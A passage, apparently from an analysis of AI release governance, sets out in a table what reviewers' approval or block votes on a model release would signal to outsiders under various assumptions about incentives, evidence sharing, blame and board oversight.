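None of the company documents discussed here describes an approval step in which several named reviewers each cast a recorded vote. The table therefore shows what such votes would reveal under different assumptions, and its last two rows cover arrangements like OpenAI's.

| Assumptions | What an approval would tell an outsider | What a block would tell an outsider |
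|---|---|---|
| Reviewers want different things; the vote is final and carries no blame | The reviewer prefers release to the status quo, or is sure that a colleague will block | The reviewer prefers the status quo, or is sure that a colleague will block |
| Reviewers want different things; the developer can revise and resubmit | This version is acceptable to the reviewer | The reviewer either objects to the model or hopes for a better version |
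| Reviewers share a goal and a threshold, have separate evidence and vote strategically without discussion | Weak evidence of safety, since the reviewer may have had doubts and relied on colleagues | Usually strong evidence that the reviewer found something worrying |
| Reviewers share a goal and a threshold, and pool their evidence honestly before voting | The combined evidence favours release; further approvals add nothing | The combined evidence is against release |
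| Reviewers have all read one report and have no other evidence | The report met the reviewer's standard; further approvals add little | The report fell short of the reviewer's standard, or the reviewer misread it |
| Blocking is costly to the reviewer | The reviewer may object, but not enough to bear the cost, or expects someone else to block | The reviewer objects strongly and doubts that anyone else will block |
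| Approving a model that later causes harm brings blame | The reviewer is more confident than the group's interests require | The risk may be small enough that the group would do better to release |
| Advisers recommend and one person decides | The decision-maker accepts the risk; the advisers may have objected | The decision-maker prefers to wait; the advisers may have favoured release |
| A board can reverse a release but need not vote | Silence is weak evidence of safety, since the board may not have examined the model | A reversal shows that the board disagreed with management |
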